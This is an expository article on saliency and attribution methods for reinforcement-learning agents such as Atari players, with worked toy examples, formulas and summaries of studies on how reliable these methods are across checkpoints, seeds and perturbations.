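# Saliency over time in reinforcement-learning agents, and its sensitivity to initialisation and noise

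## What a trained agent computes and what a saliency score measures

Saliency analysis is a family of methods for finding which parts of a neural network's input influence its output. Researchers developed it mainly for image classifiers, where it usually produces one heatmap per image. Since the mid-2010s, they have also applied it to reinforcement-learning agents, which are neural networks that learn by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. An agent makes thousands of decisions in a row, and its network changes during training, so researchers also track saliency through a game or from one stage of training to the next. The resulting curves are less trustworthy the more they change for reasons unrelated to what the agent learned, such as the random numbers its training started from or small disturbances in its input.

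### One decision in Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The player has five lives and four possible actions (do nothing, fire, right, left), according to the documentation from Farama, which maintains the standard research version of the game. The agent's observation is the screen, a grid of 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values each, or 100,800 numbers between 0 and 255. After every action, the game returns a new observation and a reward, which in Breakout is the points for any brick the ball has just hit. One complete game is called an episode.

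Strictly, the state is the full situation in the game, and the observation is the part of it that the agent receives (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). Papers on saliency usually use "state" for whatever goes into the network at one step, and that looser usage does little harm here.

The agents that Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, examined are a good concrete case. Their software turns each frame grey, shrinks it and crops it to 80 by 80 pixels, which leaves 6,400 numbers between 0 and 1. The network turns these into one raw score per action, called a logit, plus one further number. A formula called softmax converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

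$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

If the logits are 2 for right, 1 for left and 0 for the other two actions, the agent moves right with probability 61% and left with probability 22%. The policy is the rule that maps observations to action probabilities.

The remaining number is the value estimate, the agent's prediction of the reward still to come. Later rewards usually count for less. Greydanus and colleagues discount by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a brick that the ball will hit in 100 steps is worth about 37% of a brick hit now. Another common design, the deep Q-network (DQN), has no separate policy output. It predicts a Q-value for each action, which is the reward expected if the agent takes that action now and then carries on as usual. The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value. Q-values reflect both how good the position is and how much better one action is than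 another. For example, when the ball is already past the paddle, all four Q-values are low and nearly equal.

A single frame does not show whether the ball is rising or falling. The deep agents in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) therefore receive a frame stack, the last four black-and-white frames together, so each screen position has four inputs and four saliency scores. Greydanus and colleagues instead feed in one frame at a time and give the network a recurrent memory of 256 units whose contents carry over from step to step. The output then depends on every frame since the episode began, but a saliency map of the current frame leaves out the influence of earlier frames through memory.

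### Weights, checkpoints and seeds

What the network computes depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies and adds. (The dimensions that Greydanus and colleagues give imply about 1.1 million of them.) At the start of training these are random numbers, and the agent plays accordingly. Training then adjusts them in small updates. In Q-learning, for instance, an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in state $s'$ corrects its prediction by

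$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The old prediction moves towards the reward just received plus the best prediction available one step later. A DQN makes the same kind of correction by shifting its weights.

Training produces a sequence of weight settings $\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$, with $\theta_0$ random. A checkpoint is a saved copy of one of them. Greydanus and colleagues trained for 40 million frames and compared checkpoints ten million frames apart, starting with the untrained network. Delfosse and colleagues tested their agents every 500,000 frames and kept the checkpoint that scored best, so "the trained agent" in a paper may not have the final weights $\theta_T$.

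The seed is the number from which a computer generates all the random choices of a run. It fixes the initial weights $\theta_0$, and normally also which actions the agent tries by chance and any chance events in the game, so retraining from another seed normally changes all of these. Papers also use seeds for test games. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents from three seeds, then evaluated each agent in environments with four other seeds. Only a change in the training seed produces a different network.

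### The five things a score depends on

Most saliency methods build on the derivative or on something close to it. The derivative of the logit for "right" with respect to one pixel's brightness is the change in the logit divided by the change in brightness, as the change in brightness shrinks towards zero and all other pixels stay fixed. If it is 3, then raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the size of the derivative to rank the pixels of a photograph by how much a small change in each would move the score. In a network, the derivative is the slope of a straight-line approximation around one particular image, so it doesn't reliably predict the effect of a large change, such as erasing the ball.

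A saliency score is then a function of five things,

$$s = S(i, o, x, \theta, m)$$

where $i$ is the input being scored, $o$ the chosen output, $x$ the state, $\theta$ the weights and $m$ the method. People often speak of "the saliency of the ball" as though the ball alone settled the number, but each of the other four can change it.

The choice of output matters a good deal. Greydanus and colleagues drew separate maps for the policy and the value estimate, and found that the most salient regions generally differ greatly between the two. For agents with Q-values, *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) reports considerable differences between explaining the choice of action and explaining the value of the state. An input can also change an action's probability without changing its logit. In the example above, an input that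 lowers the logit for left from 1 to 0 raises the probability of right from 61% to 71%, although the logit for right stays the same. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores because a class's probability can similarly rise when only the scores of other classes fall.

Saliency's dependence on the state is easiest to see in a system with only three variables. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies gradient saliency to the Lorenz-63 system, a set of equations whose trajectories circle one of two lobes and occasionally switch to the other. It shows that saliency is weak on each lobe and peaks in the region between them, where a small push determines which lobe the trajectory circles next. An agent's saliency may similarly rise when its decision is finely balanced, even if the agent has learned nothing new about the ball.

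A saliency score also depends on the method used to compute it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, covered parts of the same photograph with grey squares of different sizes and measured how the output changed. The main subject stood out only when the squares were large.

### Sensitivity, attribution and reliance

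Researchers use saliency scores to answer three questions that are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. Attribution is how much of the current output to credit to the input. Reliance is whether the agent's behaviour depends on the thing the input depicts.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between sensitivity and attribution with a model of two investments, in which the capital after ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. An extra dollar in $x_2$ yields almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in $x_1$, so $C$ is far more sensitive to $x_2$. This is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar. But if $x_1$ is $100,000 and $x_2$ is $1,000, the first investment contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second contributes $10,000. Attribution measures these contributions, so it ranks $x_1$ higher and is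 the right measure for explaining where the existing capital came from.

Sensitivity and attribution also differ in their units. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and attribution in units of output. For a Breakout value estimate, that means points per unit of brightness for sensitivity and points for attribution. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the two by the rule that the contributions of all inputs should sum approximately to the output, which derivatives need not do. A common attribution method multiplies the derivative by the input, so a black pixel on an Atari screen, which has the value 0, gets no credit however large its derivative, even if a ball appearing there would change the agent's decision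 completely.

Reliance is harder to measure because it depends on the game as well as the pixels. The best-known example comes from Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Delfosse and colleagues produced maps for standard deep agents that highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed consistent with sensible play. They then made the opponent's paddle invisible but let it keep playing. Agents that had been winning ordinary games by about 16 points fell to the level of random play, which loses by about 21. This happened because the opponent is programmed to follow the ball's height with a slight delay, which makes its paddle an excellent stand-in for the ball. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball had a correlation of 0.996.

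The agent's output may well have been sensitive to all three objects, as the maps indicated, but the maps did not show that play would collapse without one of them. Delfosse and colleagues found the problem using a different kind of agent, which bases its decisions on readable quantities such as the distance between two objects. When they removed the opponent from that agent's inputs, it learned to play both the normal game and the altered one, so Pong can be played without tracking the opponent's position.

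*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tests agents mostly on simplified games, which people handle at least as well as the originals, because an agent might fail in any unfamiliar-looking game, whatever it relied on before. In one Pong variant, the opponent stays visible but stands still whenever the ball approaches the agent. This is a better test than hiding the paddle, because each frame on its own still looks much like Pong. The combination of positions is new to the agent, however, so unfamiliarity could still explain some of a failure. A collapse in performance shows that the agent needs the opponent's paddle, but not that it ignores the ball.

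Changes in saliency also failed to match changes in behaviour in Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score is often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, altered the score display in four ways, such as freezing it or showing random numbers. The agent's play worsened by differing amounts, but the score's saliency over time stayed close to that in the unaltered game. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The agent therefore depended on the display in some way, but the display's saliency was almost no help in predicting which alterations would worsen play. Atrey and colleagues also collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, and found further experimental support for three. They recommend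 using the maps to form hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by changing the game.

### Two clocks

"Over time" can refer to steps within an episode or to updates during training. Within an episode of a trained agent, the weights $\theta$ are fixed while the state $x$ changes, so changes in saliency do not reflect learning. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) plotted the paddle's saliency within an episode. It peaked as the agent moved to intercept the falling ball, with a smaller peak about six steps later as the ball went past.

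The weights change during training, and the researcher chooses whether the states used to measure saliency change too. If each checkpoint is measured on states from its own games, saliency may change only because the states differ. An untrained Breakout agent loses the ball almost at once and rarely faces a wall with a hole in it, so saliency on holes could rise during training just because there are more holes. Measuring every checkpoint on the same fixed collection of states, called a probe set, removes this ambiguity. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) use a probe set of 50 inputs, so they can attribute any change in the curve to the weights. (The "attention" in the title is grouped saliency, not a component of the network.) They also tried regenerating the states at each evaluation and got similar results.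 The drawback of a fixed set is that early checkpoints are measured on positions they would seldom reach by themselves.

### Two meanings of sensitivity to initialisation

"Sensitive to initialisation" refers to two properties, one that a saliency method should have and one that researchers usually hope it lacks.

A researcher can test whether a saliency map depends on what an agent learned by replacing the agent's trained weights with random ones and drawing the map again for the same state. If the map does not change, it reflects the picture, perhaps its edges and bright objects, and cannot be evidence of anything the agent learned. Huber, Limmer and André ran tests of this kind on Atari agents. The untrained checkpoint at the start of a training curve also has random weights, so it provides a similar comparison without extra work.

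The other property is that two agents whose training runs differ only in their seed should have similar maps for the same state, provided they learned the same things. If the maps differ widely, a finding about one agent can't be generalised to the game or the training algorithm. The difference may come from an unstable method or from agents that learned different things. For example, two Pong agents could reach the same score with one following the ball and the other following the opponent's paddle, and their maps should then differ. Telling these causes apart takes a test of behaviour, such as hiding the paddle from both agents.

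## Computing a saliency score for a single decision

The main methods are easiest to compare on an agent small enough to work out by hand. Suppose an agent has two inputs and two actions, right and left. Its logit for right is $z = x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$ and its logit for left is always 0, so softmax reduces to the logistic function:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

At the observation (1, 1), the logit is 1.5 and the agent moves right with probability 0.82. The first input has twice the weight of the second. With ordinary settings, every method below ranks the first input higher, but the gap between the two scores varies by method.

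### Gradients

Gradient saliency is the absolute value of the derivative, $|\partial o / \partial x_i|$, where the output $o$ can be a logit, a probability or a value estimate. The toy agent's logit has the gradient (1, 0.5) at every observation. The gradient of the probability is that gradient times the slope of the logistic curve, $p(1-p)$. At the observation (1, 1) the slope is 0.149, so the gradient of the probability is (0.149, 0.075).

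These two gradients diverge as the agent becomes more certain. At the observation (5, 5), the probability of moving right is 0.9994. The logit gradient is still (1, 0.5), but the probability gradient has shrunk about 270-fold, to roughly (0.0006, 0.0003). So a curve of probability saliency over an episode can drop just because the decisions got easier, even though the agent's weights on its inputs haven't changed.

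With more than two actions, the gradient of a probability involves every logit:

$$\frac{\partial \pi(a)}{\partial x_i} = \pi(a)\left(\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x_i} - \sum_b \pi(b)\,\frac{\partial z_b}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The bracketed term is the input's effect on the chosen action's logit minus its average effect on all logits. An input that raises every logit equally therefore has a probability gradient of zero, even though its gradient for each logit is non-zero.

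For agents with Q-values, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, take the derivative of the chosen action's Q-value with respect to each pixel. On a Ms. Pac-Man frame, this highlighted a vague region, and they could not tell which objects mattered. Greydanus and colleagues also found gradient maps of Atari agents hard to read. They explain that the gradient is not restricted to physically meaningful changes, such as moving the ball, so it can point towards images that never occur in the game.

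### Dividing the output among the inputs

Gradient times input, $x_i \cdot \partial o/\partial x_i$, is the simplest way to turn slopes into contributions. At (5, 5), the two inputs contribute 5 and 2.5. These contributions sum to the logit, 7.5, because the toy logit is linear and has no constant term. For the probability at (1, 1), the products are 0.149 and 0.075, and their sum, 0.22, is neither the probability nor any other quantity of interest.

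*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients to fix this. The method adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial o\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the toy agent's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.818. Integrated gradients attributes 0.212 of this rise to the first input and 0.106 to the second, which add up to the full rise of 0.318. This illustrates completeness, the property that the scores of all inputs sum to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline.

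The scores explain only that difference, so they depend heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, the first input scores 0 and the second scores 0.087, which reverses the ranking. A black baseline likewise gives every black pixel a score of zero. Several proofs, each from its own set of axioms, conclude that integrated gradients is the only acceptable method, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path from baseline to input in advance.

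Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Lapuschkin and colleagues used for their curve of the paddle's saliency in Breakout, works backwards through the network. It starts with the output as the total relevance and divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If unit $j$ has activation $a_j$ and a weight $w_{jk}$ to unit $k$, the basic rule is

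$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

The fractions for each unit $k$ sum to 1, so total relevance stays the same from layer to layer and the input scores sum to the output. This is the conservation rule. If the network has constant terms, they also take a share of the relevance, and the input scores no longer account for the whole output. For the toy logit, the scores are 1 and 0.5. In networks whose hidden units pass on positive values and block negative ones, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input.

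Conservation fixes the total relevance but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose a second network computes the same logit in two stages. One hidden unit holds $x_1 + x_2$, another holds $x_2$, and the output is the first minus half the second. A common variant of LRP passes relevance back only along positive contributions. It sends all 1.5 to the first hidden unit, which divides it equally, so each input scores 0.75. On the original one-stage network, the same variant gives 1 and 0.5. The two networks produce the same output for every input, but only the original network's map ranks the first input higher. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that LRP lacks implementation invariance, the property that networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. This complicates comparisons between checkpoints or seeds,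 because training can change a network's internal structure without changing the function it computes.

### Changing the input and measuring the effect

Perturbation methods need only the network's inputs and outputs. The most basic, occlusion, replaces part of the input with a fixed value and measures how far the output falls.

$$S_i = o(x) - o(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced})$$

At (1, 1), setting the toy agent's first input to 0 lowers the probability of moving right from 0.818 to 0.622, a score of 0.195. Doing the same to the second input gives 0.087. Occlusion can still give a clearly nonzero score when the agent is nearly certain and the gradient is close to zero. At (5, 5), setting the first input to 0 lowers the probability by 0.075, more than a hundred times the gradient there. The separate scores do not generally sum to the effect of occluding both inputs together. At (1, 1),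 they sum to 0.282, but setting both inputs to 0 lowers the probability by 0.318. The scores also depend on the replacement value, just as integrated gradients depend on the baseline. Replacing either input with 1 at (1, 1) changes nothing, so both would score zero.

The method of Greydanus and colleagues blurs part of the frame, which should remove information without adding the hard edges that a grey or black square brings. For a frame $I_t$ and a location $(i,j)$, the blurred version is

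$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A(I_t) \odot M_{ij}$$

where $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. $M_{ij}$ is a mask that is strongest at $(i,j)$ and fades out as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Near the chosen location, the network receives the blurred copy; far away, it receives the original. If the ball is there, it spreads into a smudge and its position becomes less certain. Only the current frame changes, and the earlier frames stay as they were. The policy's score is half the squared change in the logits $z$, summed over all actions, and the value estimate $V$ has a separate map:

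$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z - z' \rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(V - V')^2$$

Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities. They computed a score at every fifth pixel in each direction, which required 256 blurred frames for each 80-by-80 frame, and filled in the rest by upsampling.

Squaring discards the sign, so an object that encourages an action looks the same as one that discourages it. It also exaggerates the contrast between inputs. If we occlude the toy agent's inputs with 0 instead of blurring them, they score 0.5 and 0.125, which gives the first input 80% of the total saliency, compared with 67% under the gradient.

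| Method | Output | First input | Second input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | logit | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gradient | probability | 0.149 | 0.075 | 2.0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | probability | 0.212 | 0.106 | 2.0 |
| Occlusion with 0 | logit | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Occlusion with 0 | probability | 0.195 | 0.087 | 2.3 |
| Half the squared change, occlusion with 0 | logit | 0.5 | 0.125 | 4.0 |

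Using all the logits also means that the score can be positive when the action probabilities haven't changed. This happens when a blur raises every logit by the same amount, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Blurring also can't measure the importance of empty regions, because a patch of plain black looks the same after blurring and scores zero.

Iyer and colleagues instead mask whole objects. They find each object by sliding a small template image over the screen, paint it over with the background colour, and subtract the new Q-value from the old one:

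$$w = Q(s, a) - Q(s_{\text{masked}}, a)$$

A positive $w$ means that the object's presence raises the predicted reward, as food does, and a negative $w$ means that its presence lowers it, as a dangerous ghost does. Object maps are easier to read than pixel maps, though perhaps only slightly. When 40 participants judged whether object maps belonged to a short Ms. Pac-Man clip they had just watched, they were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

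### Good states and good actions

Masking an object can lower an action's Q-value either because it makes the whole situation worse or because it makes that particular action worse. Only the second reason helps explain why the agent chose the action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish traps Black's rook and queen with a bishop move. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but earlier methods mark it as salient because removing it makes White's position much worse whatever White plays.

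Their alternative, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), first applies softmax to the Q-values to get a relative preference $P$ for each action. It then measures how much the perturbation lowers the preference for the chosen action $\hat a$:

$$\Delta p = P(s, \hat a) - P(s', \hat a)$$

The second ingredient is a penalty for disturbing the other actions. SARFA leaves out $\hat a$, applies softmax to the remaining Q-values before and after the perturbation, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ between the two results, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The score is the harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and a similarity $K$, which is low if either of them is low:

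$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

In this example, the agent assigns Q-values of 2 to right, 1 to left and 0 to the other two actions, and chooses right. The table compares three possible effects of masking an object.

| Effect of masking | Fall in chosen Q-value | Half the squared change in all Q-values | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four Q-values fall by 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
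| Only right falls by 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Only left rises by 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.29 |

The first row is the case of the white queen, which SARFA handles correctly. In the last row, the object affects only a rejected action. The penalty is meant for such cases, but $K$ falls only to 0.91, and SARFA's score rounds to 0.29 with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore makes a real difference only when the preferences among the other actions shift a lot. The scores also depend on the scale of the rewards, because softmax turns larger differences between Q-values into stronger preferences.

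Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players, who each tried to solve 15 puzzles. The players solved 57% without a map, 72% with SARFA maps, 41% with maps from the squared-change method, and 25% with maps of the fall in the chosen move's Q-value. A map that highlights irrelevant pieces is apparently worse than no map. The experiment measured whether the maps highlighted what a human needs to find the move, but Stockfish may have found it another way.

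### Insertion tests on Atari agents

A saliency map can be tested without human judges by checking whether the highest-scoring pixels affect the agent's output. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André did this for DQN agents on four games (Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite), using 1,000 states per game. For each state, they started with a fully covered screen and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen, starting with the most salient. After each step they recorded the agent's output for the action under study. If the map has found the pixels that matter, the output should rise early, so the area under the curve of output against pixels uncovered should be large.

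To separate good states from good actions, they recorded two outputs. The state-value variant uses the Q-value of the action, divided by its value on the uncovered screen. The advantage variant subtracts the average Q-value of all actions,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b} Q(s,b)$$

so anything that raises all the Q-values equally cancels out. They also ran each variant with two kinds of covering, black and random pixel values. Besides occlusion, the blur method and SARFA, they tested two general-purpose methods. RISE averages the output over thousands of random masks, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the effect of deleting patches of similar pixels.

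With black covering, occlusion did best on state value in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, and SARFA did best on advantage in Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Space Invaders. Versions of LIME did best in the remaining comparisons, including both in Breakout. The split between occlusion and SARFA makes sense given what the methods highlighted in Ms. Pac-Man. Every method except SARFA frequently highlighted the displayed score, which none of the SARFA maps that Huber, Limmer and André looked at did. The score is a good indicator of how well the game is going, but it doesn't help in choosing the next move.

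The results for Ms. Pac-Man show how much depended on the covering. (Higher is better, and the last row uncovers the pixels in random order.)

| Method and its own filling | State value, black | State value, random | Advantage, black | Advantage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
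| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Squared change, blur | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random order | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Black occlusion has the best state-value result under black covering, ahead of the three versions of LIME (2.47 to 2.83, not in the table), but falls below random order under random covering. Changing its filling from black to grey reverses this. SARFA's advantage results swing in a similar way between black and blur. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random order beat all the methods in the original comparison on advantage with random covering, and only the grey and blurred versions added afterwards did better. Greydanus and colleagues' blur method was rarely far above random order in any game. (It also did poorly in the tests with random weights, a separate matter.)

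The test is somewhat circular, because a method that masks with black produces the kind of screen that a black insertion test uses. Huber, Limmer and André also chose each method's settings, out of 4,918 combinations in total, by their results on the same test. Every state-value curve ends at 1, the value for the full screen, so an average area of 3.08 suggests that partly covered screens often got much higher Q-values than the complete one. Some agents gave even a fully covered screen a higher value than the original. The test therefore partly measures how agents react to screens they would never meet in play.

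I would not read these tables as a league table of methods. 

### A check against a known answer

Greydanus and colleagues built agents for which they knew in advance what the saliency map should show. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each Atari frame, with one bright pixel marking the action an expert agent was most likely to take. New agents learned to predict the expert's choices from these frames, through supervised learning rather than trial and error. Control agents saw hint pixels with random values, so they had to use the game itself. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

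The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. Maps of the agents with real hints highlighted the hint pixels, while maps of the control agents highlighted parts of the game. The comparison is convincing because the control agents' frames also contained hint pixels, so a method that highlights anything small and bright would have failed to distinguish the two groups.

The maps also helped non-experts. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of a hint-reading agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The share who thought the control agent had the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% to 58.1%, and the share who chose the hint-reader fell from 48.4% to 25.8%. Before seeing the maps, 67.7% said the hint-reader mainly used the ball, and afterwards 67.7% said it mainly used the hint pixels. Everyone watched the plain videos first,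 so a second viewing may account for part of the change.

This is an easy case, though, because the hint was always in the same place, revealed the answer and was unrelated to the rest of the game. In ordinary play, useful inputs carry overlapping information, as the ball and the opponent's paddle do in Pong. A method that finds a planted hint may still divide saliency between such inputs arbitrarily.

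### Limits that no method of a given kind can escape

Some failures can be proved mathematically. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are both complete and linear in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. A method is linear in this sense if, whenever a function is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function in the sum. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values, satisfy both conditions.

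The problem appears even with one input. Suppose the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. As the input increases from 0 to 1, network A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while network B's rises from 0 to 2 at an input of 0.5 and then falls to 1. Both outputs are then 1 higher than at the baseline, so any complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both networks. But increasing the input slightly above 1 raises A's output and lowers B's.

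Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this holds generally. For networks of moderate complexity, any score is compatible with any behaviour near the current input. Such a score is therefore not guaranteed to predict better than a coin toss whether, for example, the output rises or falls with an input. A zero score also does not show that the network ignores the input.

Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. In the example they are 1 and −2, which distinguishes the two networks, provided the sign is not discarded by taking the absolute value. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient correctly detects whether an output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes. How small the changes must be depends on the network, which causes problems when using gradients in practice.

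The theorem concerns the worst case, and scores might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and varied single inputs by up to 10% of their range. They tested whether the scores predicted the direction of the effect, and whether they identified the inputs with unusually large effects. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On the three image datasets, every method was about as good as guessing. None of these networks was a reinforcement-learning agent, but Atari agents also take images as input, so the result suggests that scores of single pixels may be unreliable for them too.

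They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the network directly, many times if necessary. For example, one can test whether an agent responds to a 5% change in a pixel by changing the pixel by various amounts up to 5% and looking at the output.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of a different limit. When inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable from one model to another, and complete, meaning it ranks every pair. If one model relies more on the first of two inputs and an equally good model relies more on the second, a complete and faithful ranking must change between the models, so it cannot be stable. Two Pong agents that score equally well, one by following the ball and the other by following the opponent's paddle, would be an example.

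### Shapley values for agents

Removing one input at a time fails when inputs can stand in for each other. If either of two inputs is enough for the decision, removing just one changes nothing and both score zero. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this by considering every combination of inputs. If $v(C)$ is the output when only the inputs in the set $C$ are known, the score of input $i$ among $n$ inputs is

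$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \not\ni i} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big)$$

This score is the average change in the output when input $i$ is revealed, over all orders in which the inputs can be revealed one by one. If unrevealed inputs are set to 0, the toy agent's two inputs score 0.213 and 0.105. These sum to 0.318, the same total as for integrated gradients.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, apply this to three separate questions: why the agent acts as it does (behaviour), how an input affects the reward it actually goes on to earn (outcome), and how the input affects an estimate of that reward (prediction). For behaviour, they replace unknown inputs by an average over the states that the agent really visits and that share the known values:

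$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S, a) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

Their example is a vehicle that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and gives the distance as 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives it as 2 miles. The vehicle gets −1 for each move and +10 for arriving. At the first junction, the arrow and the distance each score +0.25 for the choice to turn right. Both score 0 for the outcome, because the route to the left is equally long. Both score −0.25 for the prediction, because the remaining reward is lower than the average over the two junctions. The same sign in the same state can therefore have positive, zero or negative saliency, depending on whether the score explains the choice, the outcome or the prediction.

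*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) found that Shapley values of a value function have no relation to an agent's performance or behaviour, which matters for the value maps earlier in this section. In noughts and crosses, for example, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent draws from every position it reaches, so its value estimate is always 0 and no square has any saliency for that estimate. But when the agent has to block a line immediately, the squares that show the threat have high saliency for the game's outcome.

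In the road-sign example, the vehicle steers by the arrow and never uses the distance, yet the distance gets half the credit because it predicts the turn just as well on this route. The scores measure what information an input carries about the agent's action, which may not be what the network uses. Replacing unknown inputs independently of the known ones would give the unused distance a score of zero, but would also show the agent signs that don't exist, such as a right arrow with a distance of 2 miles. Beechey and colleagues prefer the approach behind the road-sign scores and stress that users need to know which approach produced the scores they are looking at.

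The other difficulty is the amount of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with every input. A version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states is near the limit for exact calculation, and an Atari frame has thousands of pixels. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train one network to estimate the agent's output when some inputs are unknown and another to predict the Shapley values from those estimates. On a code-breaking game with 8 inputs and 53 states, small enough to calculate the exact values, the average squared error fell below 0.01. The method also ran on versions with up to 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, and the largest needed about as many training updates as the smaller ones. Nobody can compute the true values at that size, so the networks' convergence does not show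 that the scores are right. Continuous inputs are still a problem because an agent's past experience covers them sparsely.

Beechey and Şimşek also trained the explaining networks alongside the agent, so scores were available throughout training. With one or two updates of the explaining networks for each update of the agent, the error jumped when the agent's play was improving fastest, so a curve of these scores would have been least accurate at the moments a researcher would most want to study. With ten or fifty updates, the error stayed fairly low throughout.

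## Combining scores over a group of inputs, and how the maximum behaves

A saliency map of one 80-by-80 frame contains 6,400 scores, so to draw a curve for the ball, a researcher has to turn the scores of its pixels into one number per frame. Four rules are common. For a group $G$ of $n$ inputs with saliency scores $s_i$, they are

$$\text{sum} = \sum_{i \in G} s_i, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in G} s_i, \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_{i \in G} s_i, \qquad \text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} s_i}{\sum_{H} \sum_{i \in H} s_i}$$

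where the denominator of the share runs over every group $H$, including $G$ itself.

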